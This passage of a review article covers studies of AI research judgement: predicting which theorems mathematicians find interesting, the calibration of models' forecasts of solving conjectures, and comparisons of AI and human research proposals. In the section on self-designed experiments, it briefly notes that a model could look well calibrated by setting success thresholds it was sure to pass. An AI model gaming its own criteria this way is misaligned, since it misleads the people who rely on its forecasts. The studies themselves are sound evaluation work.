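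Mistral 7B's variety seems to come from randomness. When the team turned down the setting that controls how random its answers are, its distance rose to 19.0. Pooling the answers of four models, three from the Mistral family and OpenAI's o3, reduced the distance to 9.1. Pools chosen using some problems performed equally well on others.

The second group consisted of 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the Olympiad problems received only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings, so the comparison covers people's reasons for finding a problem interesting. The competitors rated the importance of 11 possible reasons, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, on a four-level scale. For every reason, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most of the models, asked 50 times, used only one or two levels for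 each reason.

A competitor who answered the same question 50 times would probably be repetitive too. The narrow spread shows that one model can't stand in for a group of people, but it doesn't show that the model has bad taste. A follow-up with 24 problems written by models is more worrying for anyone who wants an AI system to choose its own problems. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which chance could explain, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 on the original problems. The drop may be partly because all 24 were meant to be interesting, so few were obviously dull.

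### Inferring interest from mathematicians' choices

Contest problems are very different from research, and few of the people who rated them were likely to be research mathematicians. Gangloff instead uses choices that mathematicians make in their ordinary work. The main source is Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written in Lean, with 237,115 handwritten theorems. Contributors list the main results at the top of many files, for a total of 3,205 theorems. Curators link theorems to four lists, including one of 100 famous theorems and one of undergraduate topics. Contributors also name 1,684 theorems in comments, such as "Fermat's little theorem". The three selections barely overlap.

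Gangloff assumes that a group is more likely to single out a theorem the more interesting it finds it, and models this as

interest = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

probability of selection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + interest))

Each weight *w* measures how much the group cares about one feature, and *b* reflects how often the group singles out anything. One feature is depth, the length of the longest chain of earlier results on which a theorem rests. Its weight in the model of the curated lists is 1.16, so a theorem one standard deviation deeper than an otherwise identical one has e^1.16, or about 3.2, times the odds of being on a list. Gangloff ranks each feature within a subfield, so a theorem doesn't rank higher just because every proof in its area is long.

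The table gives the AUROC within subfields, which is the chance that a theorem the group singled out ranks above one it did not. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B (an open language model from 2024), read each theorem's statement without its name and rated from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider it.

| Predictor | Main results of files | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by later theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
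| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Features of the statement only | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Theorems scored higher if they had a long proof relative to their statement, rested on a deep chain of results, drew on several subfields and differed from earlier theorems. They scored lower if a general language model assigned the wording of their statement a low probability. Once Gangloff had included these features, how often later theorems used a result added no information about its score.

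Gangloff concludes that one can predict interest in advance, but "in advance" here means after a theorem is proved and before anyone uses it. Someone choosing a conjecture to work on has only the statement. For the main results of files, most of the information was in the proof, and removing it lowered the score from 0.783 to 0.674.

The drop was larger outside formal libraries. Gangloff took 20,144 preprints from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which of a paper's results the authors stated in the introduction. Features of the statement scored 0.529, hardly better than chance, while the judge scored 0.669. The features and the judge together scored 0.601 at predicting which results later papers would cite, below the 0.625 that Gangloff got from where the authors stated a result and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma. Scientific Judge's high accuracy in maths came from an easier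 comparison, between whole papers with very different citation counts.

When the judge could also read the proofs in Mathlib, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on the curated lists. Its lead was about the same on the undergraduate list as on the lists of famous theorems, so Gangloff attributes the lead to knowing which results people teach and survey, not to remembering famous statements. The judge also did slightly better on preprints posted after its release than on older ones, so it was probably not relying on having read the papers. Gangloff tried only one other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and both models are from 2024, so the features may not match a current model's performance.

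### Shared weights and individual taste

To find out how much of this interest the three groups share, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all of them together. These shared weights scored 0.758 on the main results of files, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that group alone. As a share of the distance above chance, that is

(0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

The figures are 99% for the lists and 98% for the named theorems. But each group helped to set the shared weights, so a harder test is to fit the weights to one group and apply them to another. Weights fitted only to named theorems scored 0.706 on the main results, which keeps about 73% of the distance above chance. The groups differ, perhaps partly because a list of landmarks and a summary of a file have different purposes.

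Giving each area of mathematics its own weights did not improve predictions, even though an algebraist might value a classification most and a probabilist a sharp estimate. When Gangloff tried this with Mathlib subfields, predictions became slightly worse, by 0.010 to 0.026. There was also no improvement across about 30 categories of preprints.

This is evidence against large differences in how subfields weigh length, depth and the other measured features. It is much weaker evidence that algebraists and probabilists like the same things, because no feature records whether a theorem is a classification or an estimate. The separate weights for each subfield are also estimated from fewer examples, which makes them noisier and could hide a small difference. Gangloff limits the conclusion to what the features can express.

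Individual authors' tastes differed slightly but consistently from everybody's. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each author's papers into two halves and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from everybody's. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the author's main category. Taking individual tastes into account improved predictions by only 0.008.

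The features were least useful for choosing how to state a result. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, and kept those a computer could prove. A model trained on similar comparisons ranked the real theorem first 55% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. Nearly all of this improvement came from the text just before the theorem, which the file's authors had written to lead up to the version they chose. Without that text, the score fell to 33%, about the same as the judge's 34%, and the trained model mainly learned how the language model wrote its variants.

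Definitions were also hard to judge in advance. The features scored 0.609 at predicting which definitions contributors listed as main ones, and the judge scored 0.549. Later use of a definition was a better predictor, at 0.677, presumably because a definition is valuable for the theorems it makes possible. An AI system that invents concepts would therefore have to try them out, as AM did.

### Whether there is a fact to predict

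A model that could predict these choices perfectly might have learned something about the theorems, or only about the habits of mathematicians. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that a theorem's importance is a human judgement, not a physical constant. Logically, all theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so their importance must come from the value people give them.

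Mathematicians used to be able to judge a result largely by how hard a problem it solved. Braverman argues that they have to reconsider what they reward now that AI can easily produce hard proofs. Braverman thinks outsiders are wrong to dismiss this as moving the goalposts, and compares it to appraisers cutting the price of gold as soon as someone discovers how to make it. AI can help mathematicians explore and evaluate, Braverman writes, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

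If mathematicians stop valuing difficulty, a model trained on their past choices will go on recommending long, deep proofs, because the features that best predict which theorems interest them are closely tied to difficulty. Gangloff gave an automated prover 32 attempts at each of several thousand Mathlib theorems. It proved 38% of randomly chosen theorems but only 8% of those that mathematicians had singled out.

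The best reason to treat interest as measurable is that the same pattern appears in libraries built by different communities. Metamath and HOL Light are, like Mathlib, libraries of computer-checked mathematics, but they have different contributors and logical foundations. Gangloff applied the weights from Mathlib to Metamath's theorems without refitting them, and they predicted which theorems were on a list of 100 famous ones almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (0.769 against 0.778). In HOL Light, the Mathlib weights predicted which theorems were named after a person better than the library's own weights did (0.749 against 0.715). The weights would be unlikely to carry over if interest were arbitrary.

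But the 100 famous theorems are the same list that Mathlib's curators use, and theorems named after people have the same names everywhere. These results are therefore better evidence that famous theorems look alike in different libraries than that communities independently reached the same judgement. The weights did worse on choices more specific to Metamath. They scored 0.547 at predicting which theorems its contributors had linked to a textbook, and 0.416, below chance, for theorems with names such as "commutative law".

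Evidence from different periods is somewhat better. Weights fitted to the preprints from 2010 to 2018 scored 0.587 at predicting which results authors put in the introductions of papers from November 2025 to August 2026, compared with 0.590 for weights fitted to the newer papers. AI was already proving research results by then, but authors had apparently not yet changed which results they put in their introductions, although predictions this weak could miss a real change.

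Gangloff does not claim to have found a standard of interest that is independent of people, and accepts that mathematicians may agree only because they have learned together to value the same things. This is compatible with much of what Braverman argues. The price of gold also depends on what people want, and appraisers can usually estimate it well. They go wrong when something changes what people want, and Braverman thinks proofs that are easy to produce change what mathematicians want.

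Other mathematicians expect AI to produce interesting work whatever happens to these standards. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, predict that it will produce a lot very soon, but they want mathematicians to concentrate on judgement and vision. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon surpass people at most or all aspects of mathematics, which could include choosing the questions. Braverman answers that even if an AI system proposed better questions than any mathematician, it would still depend on people to find them worth asking.

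Gangloff suggests that an AI system exploring mathematics could use the shared weights by default and adjust them slightly for the person or community it works for. Mishra and colleagues say the problems AI systems recommend could influence what people later find interesting. A model could then agree with mathematicians more closely over time because they had adopted its preferences.

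## Whether a model's confidence matches its success

A mathematician who has found an interesting problem still has to guess whether it can be solved. A language model can make a similar guess by stating the probability that it will solve the problem. If it does this for many problems and then tries them all, the results show how far to trust its probabilities.

### A hundred conjectures

On 12 August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They chose this field because several of them work in it and could judge the answers. They asked for conjectures that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. To stop it from choosing only easy, obscure problems, they asked for 50 little-known conjectures and 50 that specialists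 would probably recognise. The model gave each one a probability of success between 50% and 99%.

One of the better-known conjectures is that a drum shaped like a regular pentagon has a lower note than any other five-sided drum of the same area. The model estimated that it had an 85% chance of settling this conjecture, but it did not settle it.

The model worked on the list until 1 September. It could search the literature, run calculations and divide the work among several copies of itself. It looked for counterexamples as well as proofs, and recorded the smallest gap that remained in each unfinished argument. When one copy proposed an answer, another checked it. Each accepted answer also has a version in Lean.

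Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind. One model therefore translated each Lean statement back into English, and another compared the translation with the original. This caught missing conditions in two theorems, which the team corrected. Lean's library lacks some of the geometry that the harder proofs need, so the Lean versions of those proofs assume some geometric facts without proving them.

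On the 87 conjectures left after the team removed unsuitable ones, the model's probabilities added up to almost 54 solutions. It found nine.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

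The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351. A constant confidence of 50% would have given a better Brier score of 0.25, and a constant 10% would have given 0.093.

The request may have inflated some of the forecasts. Nearly half were below 60%, just above the minimum, and a model that has to list 100 conjectures may round up its forecasts for the doubtful ones. But this can't explain why the model solved only three of the eight conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%.

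Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a reduction for a proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from a simpler claim, which still needs a proof. For its only 90% forecast among the 87, the model reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. For one of its 85% forecasts, it reduced the conjecture to whether two quantities had the right sign, which it also could not settle.

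### How far to trust the ranking

The forecasts worked better as a ranking than as probabilities. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.

However, there were only nine successes, and they rest on about six separate arguments, because one argument settled two linked problems about magnetic fields and another settled three linked problems about a class of surfaces. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91. This interval includes 0.5, the value expected by chance, so the model may have had no ability to rank the conjectures.

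Picking the little-known conjectures would have predicted which ones were solved as well as the model's forecasts did. Eight of the nine solved conjectures came from the little-known half of the list, so this rule would have reached an AUROC of about 0.72 on the 92 that were open at the time, the same as the model. The forecasts probably add some information, because their AUROC was 0.73 among the little-known conjectures alone. Among the better-known ones it was 0.17, but that figure depends on a single solved conjecture, to which the model had given the minimum of 50%.

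The model may also have worked harder on the problems it rated highly, so some forecasts may have come true partly because of the extra effort. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much computing each problem received. They accept in an appendix that their results therefore do not show that working only on the top-rated problems would have saved computing.

### Correcting forecasts from past results

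Someone with this record could correct the model's next forecasts. A simple way is to turn each probability into odds and divide the odds by a fixed number, which for these 87 conjectures is about 16:

corrected odds = stated odds ÷ 16

The correction divides the odds of each forecast by 16, which lowers the probabilities but keeps their ranking. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 0.25 to 1, or a probability of 20%. Similarly, 70% becomes 13% and 50% becomes 6%. The corrected forecasts add up to about nine solutions, the number the model found, and the Brier score falls from 0.351 to about 0.087.

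Most of this improvement comes from accounting for how rarely the model succeeds. Forecasting 10% every time gives 0.093, so the ranking contributes very little to the corrected score. The 0.087 also somewhat overstates the improvement, because the correction was set and tested on the same 87 results.

A model can therefore be well calibrated and still have poor judgement. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete, or had completed, each of 100 programming tasks. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, it gave an average chance of 73% that the work was correct, but only 35% of it was. Kaddour and colleagues then corrected these forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results. This made the forecasts almost perfectly calibrated,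 reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But a curve of this kind doesn't change how the forecasts rank the work, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, which means they still barely separated good work from bad.

Changing the instructions can sometimes make a model's estimates better at separating correct work from faulty work, which recalibration cannot do. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing models to look for bugs before giving a probability. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct work (11 points) as for faulty work (12 points), which is no better than recalibrating. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for correct work and 16 for faulty work, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

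The models also seemed to judge slightly better before the work than after it. All three had a higher AUROC when they saw only the task and the existing code than when they reviewed a finished solution in the ordinary way, but no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts a model from how hard the task is. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra may have made a similar mistake when it took plausible reductions for proofs.

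### When a correction stops working

Correcting a model's confidence requires a long record of results. Nine solutions out of 87 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5.5% to 18.5%. The lower rate would require dividing the forecast odds by about 32 and the higher rate by about 8, so an 80% forecast could be corrected to anything from 11% to 33%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the linked problems as independent. Measuring a success rate near 10% to within two percentage points would require nearly 900 independent cases, and few research fields could supply that many before the next model came out.

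The next model would then need its own correction. If it solved 40 of the 87 conjectures but gave the same forecasts, dividing the odds by 16 would make it look far weaker than it was. The right correction can also change while a single model works. A quarter of the way through the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 overestimated its chances by 31 points, but three quarters of the way through it underestimated them by 10. Applying the early correction to the late forecasts would have made them worse.

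Corrections may not carry over to a new field either. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately for each field to predict journal tiers, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 in communication and 0.36 in management. Standards within a field also change over time. A model they trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 rated about 50% too many recent pitches "exceptional", which they attributed to journals becoming more selective.

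### Forecasts of experiments the model designed

A forecast also depends on what counts as success, which a model can decide when it designs its own experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for success and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Other AI agents then ran the experiments, including those the proposing models had ranked last.

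The proposing models' forecasts of their own results were more accurate than giving the average success rate each time. But they were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written plans. The proposing models had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, but this apparently did little to improve their forecasts.

The thresholds greatly affected how often the experiments succeeded. Among the experiments that reviewing models judged sound, those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT models usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, so that a lucky result would not be enough, while the Claude models usually required only the estimate itself to pass. The lower pass rate therefore doesn't mean that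 the GPT models had worse ideas.

In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and all three reviewing models read all four results as support for it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 points and failed. A model could therefore look well calibrated by setting thresholds it was sure to pass, without knowing which ideas were good. This is harder with a conjecture somebody else has already stated.

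### Stated confidence and token probabilities

In all of these forecasts, the model wrote down a number. Gong and colleagues instead measured confidence using the probabilities a model calculates as it generates text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers took the probabilities for the four tier labels, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the largest as the model's confidence. When a model writes "80% confident", it generates the "80" like any other text, so the number need not match the probability it gave to its answer.

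A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated if it has been trained on outcomes. Suppose 60% of a certain kind of pitch belong in the "strong" tier and the rest in "fair". With the loss that Gong and colleagues used for fine-tuning, a model that gives "strong" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 1.23. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the probabilities towards the true frequencies.

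After this training, GPT-4.1-nano had an average ECE of 0.092 across the eight fields. In every field, it was the best calibrated of the three models that Gong and colleagues trained. The two Qwen models averaged 0.13 and 0.14. GPT-5.5, which had no such training and answered without reasoning, had an average ECE of 0.626. It chose the right tier 32% of the time, but its average confidence was about 95%. A model can assign a high token probability to a wrong answer.

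Written reasoning makes these probabilities harder to interpret. After a model has argued for one idea, it is very likely to name that idea, even if the argument was poor. Mule and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two methods would do better on a leaderboard, therefore advise against comparing the token probabilities of models that reason first with those of models that answer directly.

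Their results also show that a model can have a low ECE and still predict poorly. Qwen3-8B's ECE rose from 0.094 before training to 0.139 after, but its Brier score improved from 0.251, about the same as saying 50% every time, to 0.168. The untrained model had the lower ECE mainly because it could barely predict which method would win and gave probabilities that reflected this.

For most research questions, a model's confidence that it will succeed can't be read from the probability of a single token. A proof may run to thousands of tokens, and the probability of its exact wording is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Users also can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models. Often the only option is to ask the model how confident it is.

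### What experts know about their own answers

Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to predict the outcomes of physics, chemistry and biology experiments, and to rate on five-point scales how confident they were and how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave, so even recalibrated ratings would not help anyone choose an experiment.

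The experts were also right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to predict to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The most predictable questions must have been a small group, probably no more than a fifth of the total, or the experts' overall accuracy would have been higher. The models also did better on questions the experts had rated as predictable, so the experts' ratings were a better guide to when a model would be right than the model's own confidence.

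The management experts whom Gong and colleagues recruited were about as confident when they chose the wrong tier (an average of 3.46 on a five-point scale) as when they chose the right one (3.58), and chance could explain the difference. Familiarity with the topic did not predict success either.

Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. A chemist can often tell whether a result follows from established principles. A short pitch leaves out some of what determines where an article appears, so an editor has little basis for knowing when a guess is likely to be right.

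### Sending uncertain cases to people

If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, people can use it for triage, letting the confident cases go ahead and reviewing the rest. Gong and colleagues tested this by sorting the fine-tuned models' answers by confidence. The table shows how often the models chose the right tier, averaged over the three models they trained in every field.

| Answers kept | All eight fields | Psychology | Management | Political science |
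|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 10% | 94.6% | 100% | 97.2% | 81.7% |
| Most confident 25% | 84.7% | 98.0% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| Most confident 50% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 68.3% | 64.0% |
| All | 60.8% | 81.3% | 58.3% | 54.3% |

The 94.6% is high, but the most confident tenth contains only 12 pitches in management and 20 in each of the other fields. In management, accuracy is 20 points lower for the most confident quarter than for the most confident tenth. The models may also be most confident about pitches whose topic reveals the journal. Psychology and economics, where this seemed most likely, are among the fields with the best results. If so, triage would speed up decisions on articles about certain topics, whatever their quality.

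Agreement between models can be another sign of confidence. In management, all four fine-tuned models chose the same tier for 51 of the 120 pitches, and they were right about 36 of these (71%). Gong and colleagues point out that the models were right about all 14 of the 51 that were truly "exceptional". But an editor doesn't know which pitches are truly exceptional, so they would also need to know how many of the 15 wrong answers were "exceptional".

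Sending uncertain cases to people raises accuracy only if people do better on those cases than the model. In management, they probably would not. The models were right on about 48% of cases in the half where they were least confident, while the experts' majority vote scored 41.6%. If the experts did equally well on the uncertain half, giving them those cases would lower overall accuracy from about 58% to 55%. An editor who cares more about ideas than about journal tiers might still prefer to send those cases to experts.

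Gong and colleagues point out that a rule combining the experts' vote with a pair of fine-tuned models could be right on at most 77.5% of the 89 untied pitches, the share on which either the vote or the pair was right.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

On their own, the models were right on 56 of the 89 pitches, or 62.9%. To reach the maximum, an editor would have to overrule them on all 13 pitches where only the experts were right, and on no others. Confidence is little help in finding those 13, because the experts' confidence was uninformative and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in management than in any other field. An editor who always sided with the experts would gain those 13 pitches but lose the 32 that only the models got right.

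## Research proposals by AI compared with research by people

A system that proposes its own research also needs judgement to choose one problem and one approach out of many. Researchers have tested this judgement by comparing AI proposals with human ones, carrying out both kinds, and checking whether models propose research that a field later pursues.

### Ideas that nobody had tried

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an early large comparison, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one research idea each and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. All the ideas were about prompting, which means finding better ways to word or structure requests to a language model. A model then rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell the AI ideas from the human ones only half the time,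 no better than chance.

Without knowing where the ideas came from, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews. The table gives the average scores, from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the system | AI ideas, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
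| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and this result held in each of the team's analyses. The small differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance.

The system wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were not near-duplicates, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The human ideas were less carefully selected. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. So the experiment compared the system's highest-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary human ones.

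The system also seems to have been better at writing ideas than at choosing among them. When one of the researchers picked 49 ideas from its output, only 17 were also among the system's picks, and the researcher's selection scored higher on every measure. The system's ranking method matched the reviewers' judgements about which ideas were good 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

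The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well even if it would be hard to carry out.

### What happened when researchers carried them out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested the ideas in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from their preferred topics. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Wen and colleagues later took their unpublished comparisons from this study.

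| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On each measure, scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than scores for the human ideas, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not whether they were worse than the human ideas.

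Poor execution does not seem to explain the fall. Reviewers found that both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely and written code of equal quality. Six AI ideas called for human evaluations, such as having native speakers rate a model's answers, and the researchers had to replace these with cheaper automatic ones. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

Chance in the initial scores may explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for the system's full set of 49. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full set. If these differences came only from lenient or strict reviewers, they would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on effectiveness.

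The reviewers' comments suggest a partial explanation for the change in scores. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed an idea would work when they judged it. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and weak experimental designs that they had overlooked. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, and the correlation between excitement scores for the AI ideas was negative.

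The experiment therefore also tested the experts' judgement, and they did badly. They had expected the AI ideas to be more effective by more than a point, but the experiments did not confirm this. Wen and colleagues likewise found that specialists could not predict which of two ideas would do better.

Implementing an idea is still an imperfect test of it, because the result depends on who implements it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet propose ideas for two tasks in training language models. When Claude implemented its own ideas, 84% ran on one task and 90% on the other, compared with 42% and 78% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas.

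### When models do the rating

A model can be good at planning research without being good at choosing what to research. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) tested planning separately in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* by having experts set the goals of eight projects. For each project, a researcher who worked on the topic and three AI models from 2025 wrote one-page plans. Four physicists, all members of the research team, rated the plans without knowing who or what had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

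Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, rated the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether the physicists or the models were right. But the models correctly identified the source of all 32 plans, so they may have been responding to features of AI writing.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a weaker version of the same preference when GPT-4.1 rated 70 proposals, some written by pairs of people and others by people working with AI. The model's average rating was 3.90 for the proposals written with AI and 3.76 for the others, while human judges rated the two groups about equally. Such a preference could mislead any system that learns to propose ideas from a model's judgements, such as Scientific Thinker, the idea-writing model that Tong and colleagues trained.

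It also makes comparisons that rely only on model judges hard to interpret. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Models trained to predict journal tiers scored the ideas, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the execution. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution. Li concludes that ideas account for 71% of the gap in quality.

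The 71% is 2.23 as a share of the sum of the two figures, so it depends on how noisy each measure is. The idea scores have a more serious problem. Nine of the 41 human papers came from the *American Economic Review*, which is in the "exceptional" tier, and the other 32 came from a journal in the "strong" tier. But one of the two models rated 30 of the human papers (73%) "exceptional", so it overrated at least 21 by the standard it had learned from. It may have been responding to a style of research that these journals share. Three quarters of the AI papers, but only a quarter of the human papers, used a statistical design that compares changes over time between places that did and did not adopt a policy.

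### Comparing proposals with a year of published research

For their benchmark, IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues had AI agents write research proposals from the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025. They compared these proposals with papers that people released in those fields between January and August 2026, using the papers as the reference standard. The fields are machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (learned models of how an environment changes), each with between 1,136 and 5,188 papers from 2026.

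Each agent had 20 steps to search the literature, take notes and write one proposal, and it could cite only papers it had found in the search. Six models each wrote 300 proposals per field under each of four sets of instructions. Some larger runs brought the total to more than 90,000 proposals.

The first comparison covers what the proposals cite. The similarity of a proposal and a paper is the number of sources that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 20 sources and they share five, the similarity is 5 ÷ 35, or 0.14. Zhong and colleagues find the closest paper for each proposal and average these similarities to get *P*, then find the closest proposal for each paper and average those to get *Q*. The score is

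citation matching = 2 × *P* × *Q* ÷ (*P* + *Q*)

This score is high only if both averages are high. A set of proposals that all imitated one paper might have a *P* of 0.30 but a *Q* of 0.05, and would score 0.09.

To compare ideas, a language model summarises each abstract in five parts, leaving out any results. The parts are the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A search program finds the five proposals most similar to each human paper, and GPT-5.6 Luna decides, part by part, whether any of them agrees with the paper. Agreement counts for more on parts that human papers rarely share:

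weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on this part)

In automated research, for example, 38% of the human papers share their motivation with another 2026 paper, giving motivation a weight of 1.4. Only 3% share their research plan, giving the plan a weight of 5.1. The approach and plan together carry about 70% of the total weight, so a proposal with the right problem and motivation but a different approach and plan gets less than 30% of the credit.

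Researchers in the same field mostly do different things, so a perfect score would not be a sensible target. Zhong and colleagues instead set a human level by scoring human papers in the same way, comparing each with all the others in its field. The human papers scored only 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No set of proposals reached half of the human level on either measure.

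### Is the human level fair?

A paper is more likely to have a close match among thousands of other papers than among 300 proposals. To check how much this matters, Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as each field had papers, 3.8 to 17 times the original number. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the size of the pool explains little of the gap, at least for those two models.

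Researchers writing in 2026 could also read one another's work during the year, while the agents' literature stopped in December 2025. If this were the agents' main disadvantage, they should have done worse on papers from later in the year. Relative to the human level, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did about as well on ideas from April to August as on those from January to March. Its training data ended in March, so this result is also evidence against the worry that models remember the papers they are supposed to anticipate. The two models whose training ended before 2026 matched more ideas than the four newer ones, at 26% of the human level compared with 14%.

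The automatic judge is another source of error. Its decisions agreed with the majority of three people on 87.5% of problems and approaches but only 72.5% of research plans. The test used just 40 pairs, chosen so that about half matched on each part. Matching approaches are so rare among real proposals that a few false matches could make up much of the score.

### From a shared problem to a different approach

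Zhong and colleagues report the separate parts for two models. The table shows the share of human papers with a match, averaging their figures over the four fields and, for the models, over the four sets of instructions.

| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
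| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

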